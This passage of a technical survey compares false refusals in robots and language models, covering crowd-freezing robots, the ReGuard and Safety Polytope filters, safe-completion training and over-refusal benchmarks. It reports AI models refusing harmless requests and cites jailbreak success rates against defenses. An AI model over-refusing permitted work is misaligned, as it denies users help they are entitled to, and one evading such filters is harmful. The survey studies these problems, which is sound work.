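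They also prove that no rule does nearly as well as possible in every problem. If a rule is optimal in one problem, there is another problem in which its regret is arbitrarily many times larger than the best rule's. Pessimism works well if at least one good setting has many tests. Optimism works well if there is a good setting and all the worse ones have many tests, which is a harder condition to meet.

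This difference gives one argument for pessimism. Suppose a random 3 of 10 settings have unlimited tests and the other 7 have one each. The pessimistic rule then has a lower regret bound than the optimistic rule with a probability of at least 119/120. With only two settings, one of them well tested, the guaranteed probability is just one half. These results compare proven bounds, not actual regret, but in the team's simulations, pessimism was also usually better when there were more than a few settings.

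Xiao and colleagues offer a second argument, based on a new criterion that compares a rule's regret with how hard it is to estimate the best setting's value from the data. Pessimistic rules are optimal by this criterion. But it penalizes a rule only lightly for missing a good setting that the data barely cover, which is the typical mistake of a pessimistic rule, so someone who cares about missed opportunities has little reason to accept it.

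Regret measures missed opportunities and harmful choices on the same scale, which matters for safety. If a spill is much worse than a slow delivery, engineers can reasonably prefer a pessimistic rule even where it has higher regret. That preference rests on how harmful a spill is, not on a theorem that caution makes the best use of data. The case for pessimism is also stronger when competent people produced the data, because the familiar options then probably include a good one.

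### Penalties compared with an explicit failure set

Seo and colleagues later tested whether pessimistic training could replace UNISafe's explicit failure set. In the block-plucking task, UNISafe had a failure rate of 20%, compared with 33% for a safety filter trained with conservative Q-learning. A filter trained with COMBO, which applies a similar penalty to transitions generated by a world model, overrode 55% of actions but had a failure rate of 41%, the same as using no filter.

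They attribute part of the difference to what a safety filter needs from its estimates. A learner that only has to choose the best action can tolerate estimates that are all somewhat too low, as long as they rank the actions correctly. A safety filter also needs an accurate estimate of where the value crosses zero, because that is the edge of its region. A penalty shifts this edge, so the team had to use extra data to choose a new threshold for the penalised methods. Tabbara and Sibai's penalty may have worked better because labelled safe and unsafe states determined most of the barrier's shape.

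The team also trained a task policy with LOMPO, an offline method that subtracts an uncertainty score from the reward. Without the penalty, the policy did nothing useful, so pessimism was necessary. With the penalty, it still failed in 63% of attempts, and in 95% when the blocks had different sizes, weights and friction. Adding UNISafe as a filter reduced these failure rates to 26% and 36%. The filter did this by overriding 60% of actions in the first setting and 42% in the second. About a third of attempts ran out of time in the first setting, and about a quarter in the second.

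## When refusing is not safe

UNISafe halts the robot when even its fallback is too uncertain, and a halted arm beside a stack of blocks does no damage. CoCoRL's car waits before the intersection when the search finds no acceptable policy. Both methods assume, as most conservative methods do, that rejecting an action only makes the system less useful. This is true only where doing nothing is safe, which may not be the case for a robot in a crowd or a car moving at speed.

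### Why robots freeze in crowds

A robot crossing a busy room predicts where each person will walk and looks for a path that avoids them all. When the room is crowded enough, the robot finds no such path, so it stops or makes a long, needless detour. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, call this the *freezing robot problem*. Freezing is a false refusal because a workable path usually exists.

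The usual explanation is that uncertainty grows the further ahead the robot predicts. Suppose the robot estimates each person's sideways speed with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second, and avoids everywhere within two standard deviations of the predicted position. Each person then blocks a strip 1.2 metres wide one second ahead and 6 metres wide five seconds ahead, by which point a few people block the whole room. Engineers therefore tried more accurate models of walking, or held the predicted uncertainty at a small fixed value.

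Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that neither approach can solve the problem. If several people fill a corridor as they walk shoulder to shoulder towards a robot, a robot that assumes its own movements won't affect their paths will find no gap, even if it predicts those paths perfectly. More generally, each extra person takes up floor space, so a dense enough crowd leaves no free path. People get through such crowds because they make room for one another. Trautman accepts that better predictions help in sparse crowds, so uncertainty is still part of the cause there.

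### Planning for people who make room

Trautman's remedy is to predict the robot's path and everyone else's together. The planner samples combinations of paths, one for the robot and one for each nearby person. It then weights each combination by multiplying the following factor over every pair and every moment:

1 − α e^(−*d*²/(2*h*²)).

Here *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets how much room they keep, and α sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 for two paths that meet, 0.40 at a distance of *h*, and 0.99 at 3*h*. The robot takes the first step of its path in the most probable combination, then repeats the calculation with new observations.

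In the most probable combinations of paths, people bend their paths a little around the robot, and the robot bends its path around them. Trautman rejected a simpler model in which everyone gives way to the robot, because it would make the robot aggressive and possibly dangerous. With the joint model, if somebody keeps walking straight, the observations soon outweigh the expectation of cooperation and the robot goes around them.

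Trautman first tried this on ten recorded scenes of pedestrians outside a university building, giving the cooperative planner the same start and goal as one real person in each scene. Its paths were about 2% shorter than the real ones on average. A cautious planner, which assumed that people would not react to it, took paths about 6% longer than the real ones, and in two scenes it passed closer to somebody than the real pedestrian had. The test is biased towards the cooperative planner, because the crowd in the recordings had already made room for the real pedestrian.

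The main test took place in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology, where the robot had to cross 6 metres of floor at up to 0.3 metres per second. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of a person or a wall and neither the robot nor the person seemed to be avoiding a collision. Trautman counted the stopped runs as unsafe.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
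| Cautious, with detailed predictions of where people are going | 126 | 63% |
| Cooperative, with simpler predictions | 89 | 28% |
| Cooperative, with detailed predictions | 108 | 19% |

The cautious planner was the most dangerous of the three. It rejected the paths through the crowd and often made the robot creep along the walls, where it could not steer precisely enough to avoid collisions. The planner in the second row made worse predictions but was safer, so modelling cooperation probably mattered more than predicting each person accurately.

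The difference between 63% and 19% is somewhat misleading, because the cautious planner faced denser crowds. The best planner's results at each density imply that about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe if it had faced the same mix of densities. Its advantage was therefore closer to twofold than threefold. Trautman himself also made every decision to stop the robot.

Another planner drove the robot in a straight line and adjusted only its speed, stopping it if every speed carried too high a risk of collision. In crowds denser than about 0.55 people per square metre, the robot hardly moved and in effect waited for the room to empty. This was slow, but it kept the robot away from the walls. Trautman adds that people find a completely stopped robot hard to understand, since they can't tell whether it is switched off or waiting for them.

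A robot that expects people to cooperate accepts a larger region, which is unsafe if they do not cooperate. They may not even notice the robot. Trautman, Ma and colleagues report in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* that diners hardly saw an early version of their robot in crowds denser than 0.3 people per square metre. The team enlarged it to the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat, but even then no planner was reliably safe above 0.8 people per square metre.

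*Frozone* (2020) describes a method that identifies pedestrians who might cause the robot to freeze, works out the area they are likely to block, and steers the robot away from it early, without assuming that they will cooperate. The method is meant to make freezing rarer in crowds of up to one person per square metre. In denser crowds, according to the paper, freezing is difficult to avoid completely without people's help.

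### The parts of a safety filter

Pandya and colleagues divide a safety filter into three parts. A *monitor* estimates whether a proposed action would keep the system safe, a *fallback* supplies a replacement, and an *intervention rule* determines when to use it. Refusal is one possible fallback, and it is the only one in many filters for language models.

A filter is *least restrictive* if it prevents every avoidable failure and otherwise leaves the system alone. It overrides an action only when the action would make failure unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. A least restrictive filter lets the driver approach a wall until 25 metres remain, then brakes.

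With weaker brakes, the filter would have to intervene earlier. A better fallback, such as stronger brakes, can therefore enlarge the estimated safe region without new data about the wall. If the filter cannot brake or steer, any intervention comes too late once the car is heading for the wall.

### A guardrail trained on consequences

Pandya and colleagues built ReGuard (short for "recovery guardrail"), a filter for language-model agents. A *guardrail* checks a model's inputs or outputs while people are using it. Most guardrails classify text as safe or unsafe and block the unsafe text, an approach the paper calls "flag-and-block".

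ReGuard instead estimates whether the agent can still avoid a bad outcome. The agent only reads descriptions of the world, for example that an obstacle is 26 metres away and 34 degrees to the left. It encodes these descriptions and its earlier actions as a list of numbers, which is its internal state. The safe set is again the largest controlled-invariant set without failures, but it consists of internal states instead of positions and speeds. If an internal state fits several real situations, a strict version of the definition counts it as safe only if the agent can avoid failure in all of them.

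The engineers define failure by a margin measured in the world, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. Like UNISafe, ReGuard uses reinforcement learning to estimate the smallest future margin after each action, and its fallback picks the action with the highest estimate. A negative estimate triggers the fallback, so the same training produces both the monitor and the fallback. ReGuard trains in a simulator, and in all the experiments it was a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model.

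In the driving experiment, a simulated car had to pass two round obstacles and reach the end of a track. Every half second the model chose to steer left, right or straight ahead. The table shows the results when each guardrail did all the driving.

| Guardrail | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the car's exact position (upper bound) | 85% | 13% |
| Trained on labels from the upper-bound guardrail | 82% | 16% |
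| ReGuard, trained on consequences | 77% | 19% |
| Trained on labels from a language model | 44% | 56% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking, no extra training | 40% | 59% |

The second row shows that labels can work well if they come from a source that already has information about the consequences, but such a source rarely exists outside a simulator. The language models that the team tested as monitors were poor judges of which actions the car could recover from. GPT-5 rejected 94% of the actions that a good driver could have recovered from, while Llama-3.1-70B accepted nearly all actions, safe or not. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

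ReGuard rejected only 1% of the recoverable actions, but this low rate of false refusals is not enough to make it a good filter, because it detected only 56% of the actions after which its own fallback failed. Pandya and colleagues attribute the missed failures to overestimating how well the fallback can recover.

### Stopping compared with steering

The team next let three other language models drive, with a guardrail that intervened only when its monitor detected danger. They compared ReGuard with LlamaGuard, a flag-and-block classifier that they retrained for this task. LlamaGuard's only fallback was to stop the simulation.

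LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping the simulation kept the crash from being recorded. The car moved at a constant 10 metres per second and had no brakes, so in reality it would have kept going. The driving models reached the goal no more often with LlamaGuard than without protection. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three driving models, although it had trained with only one guardrail model and had no access to the driving models' internal workings.

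Adding a fallback to LlamaGuard hardly helped. The fallback was the driving policy from the second row of the table, which reached the goal 82% of the time when it controlled the car from the start. A monitor has to intervene while its fallback can still work, but LlamaGuard had learned only whether the next move would cause a crash. By the time it raised an alarm, the car was often too close for steering to prevent one.

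Refusing was dangerous in the experiment because the car had no brakes. The difference between the two guardrails would probably be smaller in a real car that can stop safely.

### Shopping and giving advice

In the shopping experiment, the agent had to bring a cart's total below $50. It could remove up to five items before a forced checkout, so doing nothing could lead to overspending. ReGuard succeeded with 7 of 8 starting carts, as did GPT-4o without extra training. The three small Llama models succeeded with 4 or 5. One with 8 billion parameters used up its removals on cheaper items and left expensive ones in the cart. With only eight carts, the difference between 5 and 7 is weak evidence. The forced checkout also matters, because a real assistant could usually decline to pay and leave the cart for its user to sort out.

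The driver-assistance experiment tested whether a guardrail can help when it has no direct control. ReGuard gave written advice to another language model that simulated a human driver, but only when ReGuard classified the driver's intended action as unsafe. One version of the driver had no special instructions, while the other followed advice only if it sounded urgent and otherwise did something different.

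| Simulated driver | Reached the goal, without and with ReGuard | Failed, without and with ReGuard | Steps with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 45%, 64% | 55%, 25% | 62% |
| Responds only to urgency | 26%, 42% | 68%, 57% | 72% |

ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering direction, so this experiment tested when to speak and how to persuade, but not whether ReGuard could work out the right action. ReGuard learned to stress the danger and write its advice in capital letters for the second driver. A real person given urgent warnings at 72% of steps might well start to ignore them, as pilots might switch off a system that pulls up needlessly.

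In a separate comparison, ReGuard and the ordinary Llama-3.2-1B model both gave advice at every step. ReGuard reduced failures only from 17% to 15% with the first driver, but from 57% to 47% with the second. An ordinary driver therefore benefited mostly from receiving the correct direction at all.

ReGuard needs a simulator that produces reliable outcomes, and many tasks for language-model agents lack one. Somebody must also specify the failure in advance, which is harder for damage to a user's reputation than for a distance or a budget, because those are easy to measure. The trained guardrail covers one fixed specification, so it would need retraining for a user who defines failure differently. Pandya and colleagues give no formal guarantee of safety, though they suggest that conformal prediction could provide a statistical one afterwards.

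### Safe completions

Unlike the simulated car, a chatbot can do part of what the user asks. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, August 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. OpenAI's earlier models learned either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. This worked badly for *dual-use* requests, which can serve either harmless or harmful purposes. The team sent o3, an earlier model, two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks. The model fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

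With *safe completions*, the model instead learns to give the most helpful response that stays within the content policy. It can answer in full, give general guidance without the dangerous details, or refuse with a reason and a safer alternative. During reinforcement learning, each response receives

reward = helpfulness × safety,

where both scores lie between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes useful alternatives as well as direct answers. With invented scores for a dual-use request:

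| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Guidance with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

General guidance receives a much higher reward than a bare refusal, so the model has an incentive to look for a partial answer. But the last response receives the highest reward, even though it slightly violates the policy. The formula therefore does not strictly enforce the policy, and its effect depends on how sharply the safety score falls for small violations.

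To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT, and another model graded the responses. Safe completions made responses to dual-use prompts safer. Safety stayed similar on harmless and malicious prompts, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illegal activity. Among safe responses, helpfulness rose by more than 1 point on a 4-point scale for malicious prompts, but only slightly for harmless and dual-use ones.

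The large gain is less impressive than it looks because the scale gave 1 point to a bare refusal and 3 to a response with concrete alternatives, so a model could gain 2 points by refusing more constructively. The small gain on harmless prompts is more relevant to false refusals, because those prompts should have received full answers.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared responses to prompts about illegal activity. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, and rated the rest as ties.

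The team also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3. GPT-5 was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, though the two models differ in much more than safety training. GPT-5's unsafe responses were also less serious on 620 biology prompts, where graders rated 15% of them as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 43% of o3's.

These tests measure whether a response breaks a policy or enables harm, but not whether the user is harmed by getting no answer. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* states that "a model can be safe if it refuses everything". That is true by this measure, but a refusal could still harm someone who urgently needs first-aid instructions.

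Later work also tries to make responses constructive, but doesn't always change when the model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to preserve the refusal boundary and steer the model towards explaining the refusal and offering alternatives. This improves the response users get when the model refuses but, by design, doesn't reduce false refusals.

### When refusal is harmless, costly or dangerous

The effect of refusing depends on what happens next if the system does nothing, and on whether anyone else can do the task.

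- **Harmless:** The situation stays safe and the user can easily get the same result another way. The coffee arm rejects a path while the cup is still on the counter, and its owner carries the cup over instead.
- **Costly:** The situation stays safe, but the user loses something that is hard to replace. A delivery robot waits at the edge of a crowded dining hall until lunch is over, and the meal it carries goes to waste.
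- **Dangerous:** The situation gets worse without action, and nobody else can act in time. A driving agent declines to steer a moving car that is heading for an obstacle.

Refusing can be safe at the start of a task and unsafe later. If the coffee arm rejects its next movement halfway across the room, with the cup tilted, the sudden stop may spill the coffee. Before the arm lifts the cup, its engineers need to check that it will be able to stop safely at every later point.

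## Refusal in language models as an estimated region

Developers teach a language model to refuse by training it on example requests, each paired with the response they want. Users can ask anything, so the model has to generalise from these examples, much as a robot generalises from demonstrations. The argument for treating the two cases alike has three steps:

1. Safety training labels a limited number of requests as ones to answer or ones to refuse.
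2. The model generalises from these labels to all other requests, which in effect draws a boundary between what it answers and what it refuses.
3. Where examples are thin, they leave the position of the boundary open, so errors should gather there.

The requests that a language model answers are its estimated safe region. Refusing a safe request is a false refusal, called *over-refusal* in language models, and answering a harmful request is a false acceptance. The region's boundary is blurred because a model may sometimes refuse a request and sometimes answer it.

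Unsafe examples are scarce for robots but plentiful for language models, because anyone can write a harmful request without hurting anybody. Language model developers instead have few examples of harmless requests that look harmful. If the argument is right, over-refusal should be worst for these requests.

An experiment in *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) fits this prediction. The researchers wanted Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse requests for political manipulation but answer other political questions. In one version, they trained it on about 40,000 manipulative requests paired with refusals and no harmless requests. Refusal of manipulative requests rose from 9% to 85%, and unsafe responses on three general tests of harmful requests fell from 26% to 0.1%. But the model also refused 74% of a standard set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, up from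 2%.

The usual way of making such data can leave gaps on the harmful side too. López-Ávila and colleagues instructed the model to write its own refusals and had a second model check them. After one attempt, 8,009 requests (20% of the total) still had no acceptable refusal. The standard recipe drops these requests, although they may be the hardest. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced the number without an acceptable refusal to 79.

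### From the convex hull to the Safety Polytope

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) cites CoCoRL as the motivation for its method, the Safety Polytope (SaP). CoCoRL accepts only policies inside the convex hull of safe demonstrations. A polytope is a region with flat faces, called *facets*.

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it encodes the text so far as a long list of numbers, its *hidden state*. SaP converts the hidden state into a list of features *f*, most of them zero, and accepts it if

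φ*ₖ*·*f* ≤ ξ*ₖ* for every facet *k*.

The weights φ*ₖ* and the limit ξ*ₖ* play the same role as the weights and cap in CoCoRL's constraints. But SaP also learns its features, whereas in CoCoRL engineers choose them.

Computing a convex hull of hidden states would be hopeless. Llama2-7B's hidden state has 4,096 numbers, and the time the standard algorithm needs for *N* points grows as *N*^2048. The hull would also be nearly useless, because in so many dimensions almost every new text would fall outside it. Chen, As and Krause therefore train the facets as a classifier, on texts labelled safe or unsafe. Let *sₖ* = φ*ₖ*·*f* − ξ*ₖ*, which is positive when a text violates facet *k*. Training minimises the sum of two kinds of penalty:

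- for each safe text, max(0, κ + *sₖ*), added up over all the facets
- for each unsafe text, max(0, κ − *sₖ*), for one facet assigned to that text

Further terms keep the weights small and most features at zero. To avoid a penalty, a safe text must satisfy every facet by a margin of at least κ, but an unsafe text needs to violate only its assigned facet by that margin. Suppose κ = 1 and there are two facets. A safe text with scores of −3 and −0.4 incurs penalties of 0 and 0.6. An unsafe text with scores of −2 and 0.3, assigned to the second facet, incurs a penalty of 0.7.

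The labels are coarse because the team labelled the hidden state at every token of an unsafe response as unsafe, even at harmless words. The facets still specialised without any information about types of harm. For example, one responded most strongly to words about kidnapping and another to words about bullying.

SaP's fallback is *steering*. When the hidden state leaves the polytope, an optimisation routine searches for a small change that brings it back inside, and the model continues generating text from the altered state. The search is approximate, so the new state may still violate a facet's constraint.

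### What steering achieved

Chen, As and Krause tested SaP against nine kinds of adversarial prompt, which are designed to get harmful answers out of a safety-trained model. They trained each model's polytope on examples of the three kinds that worked best against that model. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, to check whether the models lost ability. They also tried a version with the same polytope that made the model refuse instead of steering it.

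| Model | Attack success, without and with SaP | MMLU, no defence | MMLU, steering | MMLU, refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.9%, 0.3% | 45.8% | 45.7% | 44.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.8%, 3.3% | 63.4% | 63.3% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6%, 11.8% | 52.7% | 52.7% | 51.2% |

The average for Qwen2-1.5B combines very different results. With SaP, eight kinds of attack succeeded less than 1% of the time on average, but the ninth, which the team had kept out of training for every model, succeeded every time, with or without SaP.

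The last column shows that Ministral's polytope rejected many harmless exam questions. With refusal as the fallback, the score fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing. Steering left the score intact because a small change to the hidden state seldom changes the chosen answer. Using steering as the fallback therefore made the false rejections nearly harmless, but it did not make the region more accurate.

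MMLU is a weak test of over-refusal because few of its questions sound dangerous. The attack figures also need careful interpretation, because SaP sometimes made the models, especially Ministral, write incoherent answers under attack, which are harmless but useless.

Accurate classification was not enough for good steering. An ordinary neural network of similar size classified Ministral's texts slightly better than the polytope (93% against 91%), but steering with it left attack success at about 41%.

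### Why the hull's guarantee is lost

Suppose the coffee arm has safe demonstrations up to a tilt of 12 degrees and one recorded spill at 40. The hull of the safe tilts ends at 12. A classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from both the safe tilts and the spill puts it at 26, so it accepts a tilt of 25 degrees, which nobody has shown to be safe. SaP gains coverage in the same way. It uses the unsafe examples to place its facets, and it accepts a new type of harm if that harm violates none of the facets.

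CoCoRL's coin-flip argument for convexity also fails here, because a hidden state halfway between two others does not represent a random choice between two texts. So the safe hidden states may not form a convex region. Training penalises errors but does not rule them out, and the polytopes classified between 84% and 91% of test examples correctly. Chen, As and Krause acknowledge that SaP has no rigorous theory, and that existing results on learning polytopes rely on assumptions that are hard to verify.

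In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) asked how many facets are needed and whether they should be flat. They trained separate constraints for each of 14 harm categories. With random starting directions, a small model needed 5 to 25 facets per category. They then used a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the hidden state as mostly-zero features from which it can reconstruct the original. In this setup, two facets were best in 12 categories, one category needed three, and one had no result.

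This suggests that the boundary for a single kind of harm can be simple once the features are good. However, the number two may partly reflect the method, which sorts the unsafe examples into groups and picks the number of groups with the best separation score. Scored this way, the method cannot choose just one group.

Uehara and colleagues also replaced the flat facets with cones that enclose the unsafe examples. When they trained one model on all categories together, cones lowered the average false refusal rate from 7.9% to 3.8%, while false acceptance rose from 5.3% to 5.7%. They attribute the flat version's poor result to facets with unequal scales, so the cone shape itself may not explain the improvement.

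These figures all come from test data of the same kind as the training data. Used as a filter on a separate set of 482 prompts, a flat polytope raised the share of harmful requests blocked from 82.4% to 84.1% but lowered the share of helpful requests allowed from 96.5% to 89.3%, a tradeoff most operators would probably reject.

### Measuring over-refusal

Measuring over-refusal requires harmless requests that a model might mistake for harmful ones. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) has 250 of them, along with similar requests that are unsafe. One of the harmless requests is for how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Llama-2 refused, replying that it could not help harm a living being. OR-Bench, also from 2024, has about 80,000 such prompts, generated automatically. It also includes a subset that is hard for strong models, and some toxic prompts to identify models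 that answer everything.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, used these and two other benchmarks to measure both errors in 21 open models. These are some of their results on OR-Bench:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.5% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
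| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across the 21 models, the correlation between the two error rates was −0.032. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate provides essentially no information about how often it complies with harmful requests.

That conclusion depends heavily on Airavata, which did badly on both measures. Without it, the correlation in the published rates is about −0.40, so among the other 20 models, those that refused more harmless requests tended to answer fewer harmful ones. With so few models, this could be chance. The two Qwen2.5 models are better evidence against a fixed trade-off between the two errors, because they rarely make either one.

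Measured over-refusal can depend heavily on the benchmark. Airavata refused 41% of harmless requests on OR-Bench but less than 2% on XSTest. The choice of judge also matters, at least for harmful answers. Two language models classified every response, and their over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their rates of harmful compliance correlated at only 0.356. The judges disagreed mostly about borderline answers, such as partial help with a disclaimer. Agreement on over-refusal was easier to reach because the benchmarks already specified which requests were harmless, so the judges only had to recognise a refusal.

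The audit covers English prompts and models that mostly date from 2023 to early 2025, so its rates do not describe current systems. Its differences between social groups are more relevant to the argument about limited data. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its overall rate on the same benchmark. Airavata's highest rate of harmful compliance for any group, 9%, was on prompts about mental disability. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that safety data contain many examples of racial and religious abuse but few of abuse aimed at disabled people. A model trained on such data would learn to refuse prompts that merely mention some groups and fail to recognize attacks on others. They did not have the training data to check this.

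### Harmless words in harmful requests

A harmful request usually contains harmless parts. For example, a request for help creating a fake testimonial video includes a request for help creating a video. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls such a part a *refusal trigger* when training has taught the model to associate it with refusal.

The team used GPT-4o to extract the triggers. For each harmful training request, GPT-4o listed the harmless events and rewrote the request around them. A request for ways to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally and securely. If GPT-4o would not answer the rewritten request, the team repeated the extraction. They then produced three further versions of each trigger, each less like the original. The most distant version of the filing cabinet request was only about how to obtain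 documents safely from an office.

A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused about 4% of the triggers, and all of them after the team trained it on harmful requests alone. When the team gave ordinary harmless requests most of the weight in training, the model still refused 71% of the triggers, 64% of the second rewritten versions and 45% of the most distant ones. Refusal was less common for requests further from the harmful examples, as expected from the argument.

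Xue and colleagues also compared hidden states and found that the harmless requests a trained model refused were closer to the triggers than those it answered. This is weaker evidence because they measured closeness in the model's later layers, which may already encode the decision to refuse. Refused requests could look alike there because the model is about to refuse them.

To fix this, they trained the model to answer the triggers. They compared 248 harmless examples made this way with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. The figures below are for the same version of Llama 3, averaged over five sets of harmless requests and three sets of harmful ones.

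| Training | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 83.4% |
| Harmful requests and Alpaca | 89.6% | 0.5% |
| Harmful requests and triggers | 28.5% | 4.4% |

Far fewer examples worked much better because they were in the right place. But the model still refused over four times as many harmless requests as before training, and refusing less also let more harmful requests through. The team counted refusals by searching for phrases such as apologies, a method that can misclassify partial answers.

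The model trained with Alpaca refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems, and Qwen2.5, trained the same way, refused 30%. These problems hardly resemble harmful requests, so closeness to such requests does not explain all the refusals. For the model trained with Alpaca, refusal seems to have become close to the default response.

López-Ávila and colleagues placed their examples even more precisely, writing a harmless counterpart on the same topic for many of their manipulative requests. They then tested the model on 1,539 new pairs. Adding about 5,000 harmless counterparts to the training data cut refusals of harmless requests from 33% to 4% and refusals of harmful ones from 92% to 88%. The model wrongly refused 443 fewer requests and wrongly answered 64 more. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each wrong answer does.

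### The wording of refusals

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, identified the form of the refusals in safety data as a cause, independent of which requests the data contains. Most of these refusals open with a stock phrase, such as an apology, and then explain the problem. Kim and Kim trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, and changed only the form of the refusals.

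| Form of the refusals in training | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmful requests answered (two tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, then explanation | 39% | 2%, 2% |
| Stock phrase only | 48% | 3%, 2% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 2%, 6% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 80% | 4%, 5% |

A response that explains why something is illegal without offering help counts as a refusal. Removing the stock phrase raised coverage by 32 percentage points but slightly reduced safety on one of the two tests.

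Kim and Kim argue that a fixed opening encourages the model to link refusal with surface features, such as single words. In one test they added the stock phrase only to refusals of requests containing a particular word. When that word was "shoot", the model went from answering 88% of harmless requests about shooting, such as shooting photographs, to answering 72%. Even with a friendly opening, where every explanation began by thanking the user for asking, the model answered only 44% of the harmless XSTest prompts. The earlier sections have no counterpart to this effect, because a robot's demonstrations are labelled only safe or unsafe.

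### Why correct labels are not always enough

Over-refusal can persist even after developers add the missing harmless requests and label them correctly. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on two observations of Llama-2-7B.

At layer 13 of 32, plots of the model's hidden states showed a clear separation between harmful requests and harmless ones that look risky. The two groups overlapped more and more in deeper layers, so the model seems to lose the distinction. The plots show only a few dimensions, so the groups may remain separable in others.

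The other observation concerns the *gradient* for each training example, which gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make the desired response more or less likely. Refusals resemble one another, so the gradients for harmful requests point in similar directions and add up, while those for harmless requests vary more and partly cancel.

To see how this affects a harmless request, define its refusal margin as the logarithm of the probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer. Let *g*ᵣ and *g*ₕ be the gradients of the training loss for refusing and for helping with that request, and let *ḡ* be the combined gradient from the harmful examples. One small training step of size η on the harmful examples changes the margin by about

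η (*g*ᵣ·*ḡ* − *g*ₕ·*ḡ*).

In Llama-2-7B, the harmful gradients were more similar to *g*ᵣ than to *g*ₕ, so the change in the margin is positive. If the two products are 0.5 and 0.2 and η is 0.01, each step adds 0.003 to the margin. If nothing counteracted this for 500 steps, the margin would grow by 1.5 and the odds of a refusal over a helpful answer would rise about 4.5-fold, even though every label is correct.

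The team's remedy, GOAL, finds the ten directions that account for most of the gradients from harmful examples, and removes them from the updates for harmless requests that look risky. It also adds a penalty that separates the two groups' hidden states in the last layer. The harmful examples still pull the model towards refusal as strongly as before, so GOAL addresses only part of the cause the team describes.

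Training used 500 requests: 200 harmful, 200 plainly harmless and 100 harmless but risky-looking. The table compares GOAL with ordinary training on the same kind of data. The safety score is the share of harmful requests handled safely across four benchmarks.

| Model | Measure | Before | Ordinary training | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | Hard OR-Bench prompts answered | 62% | 58% | 70% |
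| | Safety score | 97.5% | 97.7% | 98.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | Hard OR-Bench prompts answered | 26% | 66% | 77% |
| | Safety score | 99.8% | 97.9% | 98.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | Hard OR-Bench prompts answered | 20% | 59% | 73% |
| | Safety score | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

For the two Llama models, ordinary training with the extra examples produced most of the improvement, which supports the view that sparse data was the main problem. For Gemma, the same training made over-refusal on these prompts slightly worse, and only GOAL reduced it. On Llama-2-7B, each half of GOAL reached 69% to 72% on its own, so both contributed. General ability hardly changed.

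These rates cannot be compared directly with those in the audit, because the two teams used different judges and slightly different sets of prompts. Chen, Hao and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B refused 20% of their XSTest prompts before any extra training, while Al Hasan and Biswas found that it refused about 10%.

### How far the analogy holds

**Intent.** Whether an answer causes harm can depend on a purpose that the user never states. Suppose 10,000 people ask the same question about a medicine and 20 of them intend to poison someone. Answering them all gives 20 false acceptances, and refusing them all gives 9,980 false refusals. No boundary based only on the text can separate the two groups, and more labelled text would not help. The analogy with the coffee arm still holds, because the arm has the same problem when passing trolleys shake the floor and its sensors do not record them.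 Further information might help in both cases, such as a floor sensor or proof that the user is a pharmacist. But when harm depends on something unobserved, the true safe region has to be the set of requests whose risk, given everything the model can observe, somebody has decided to accept, rather than a set of harmless requests.

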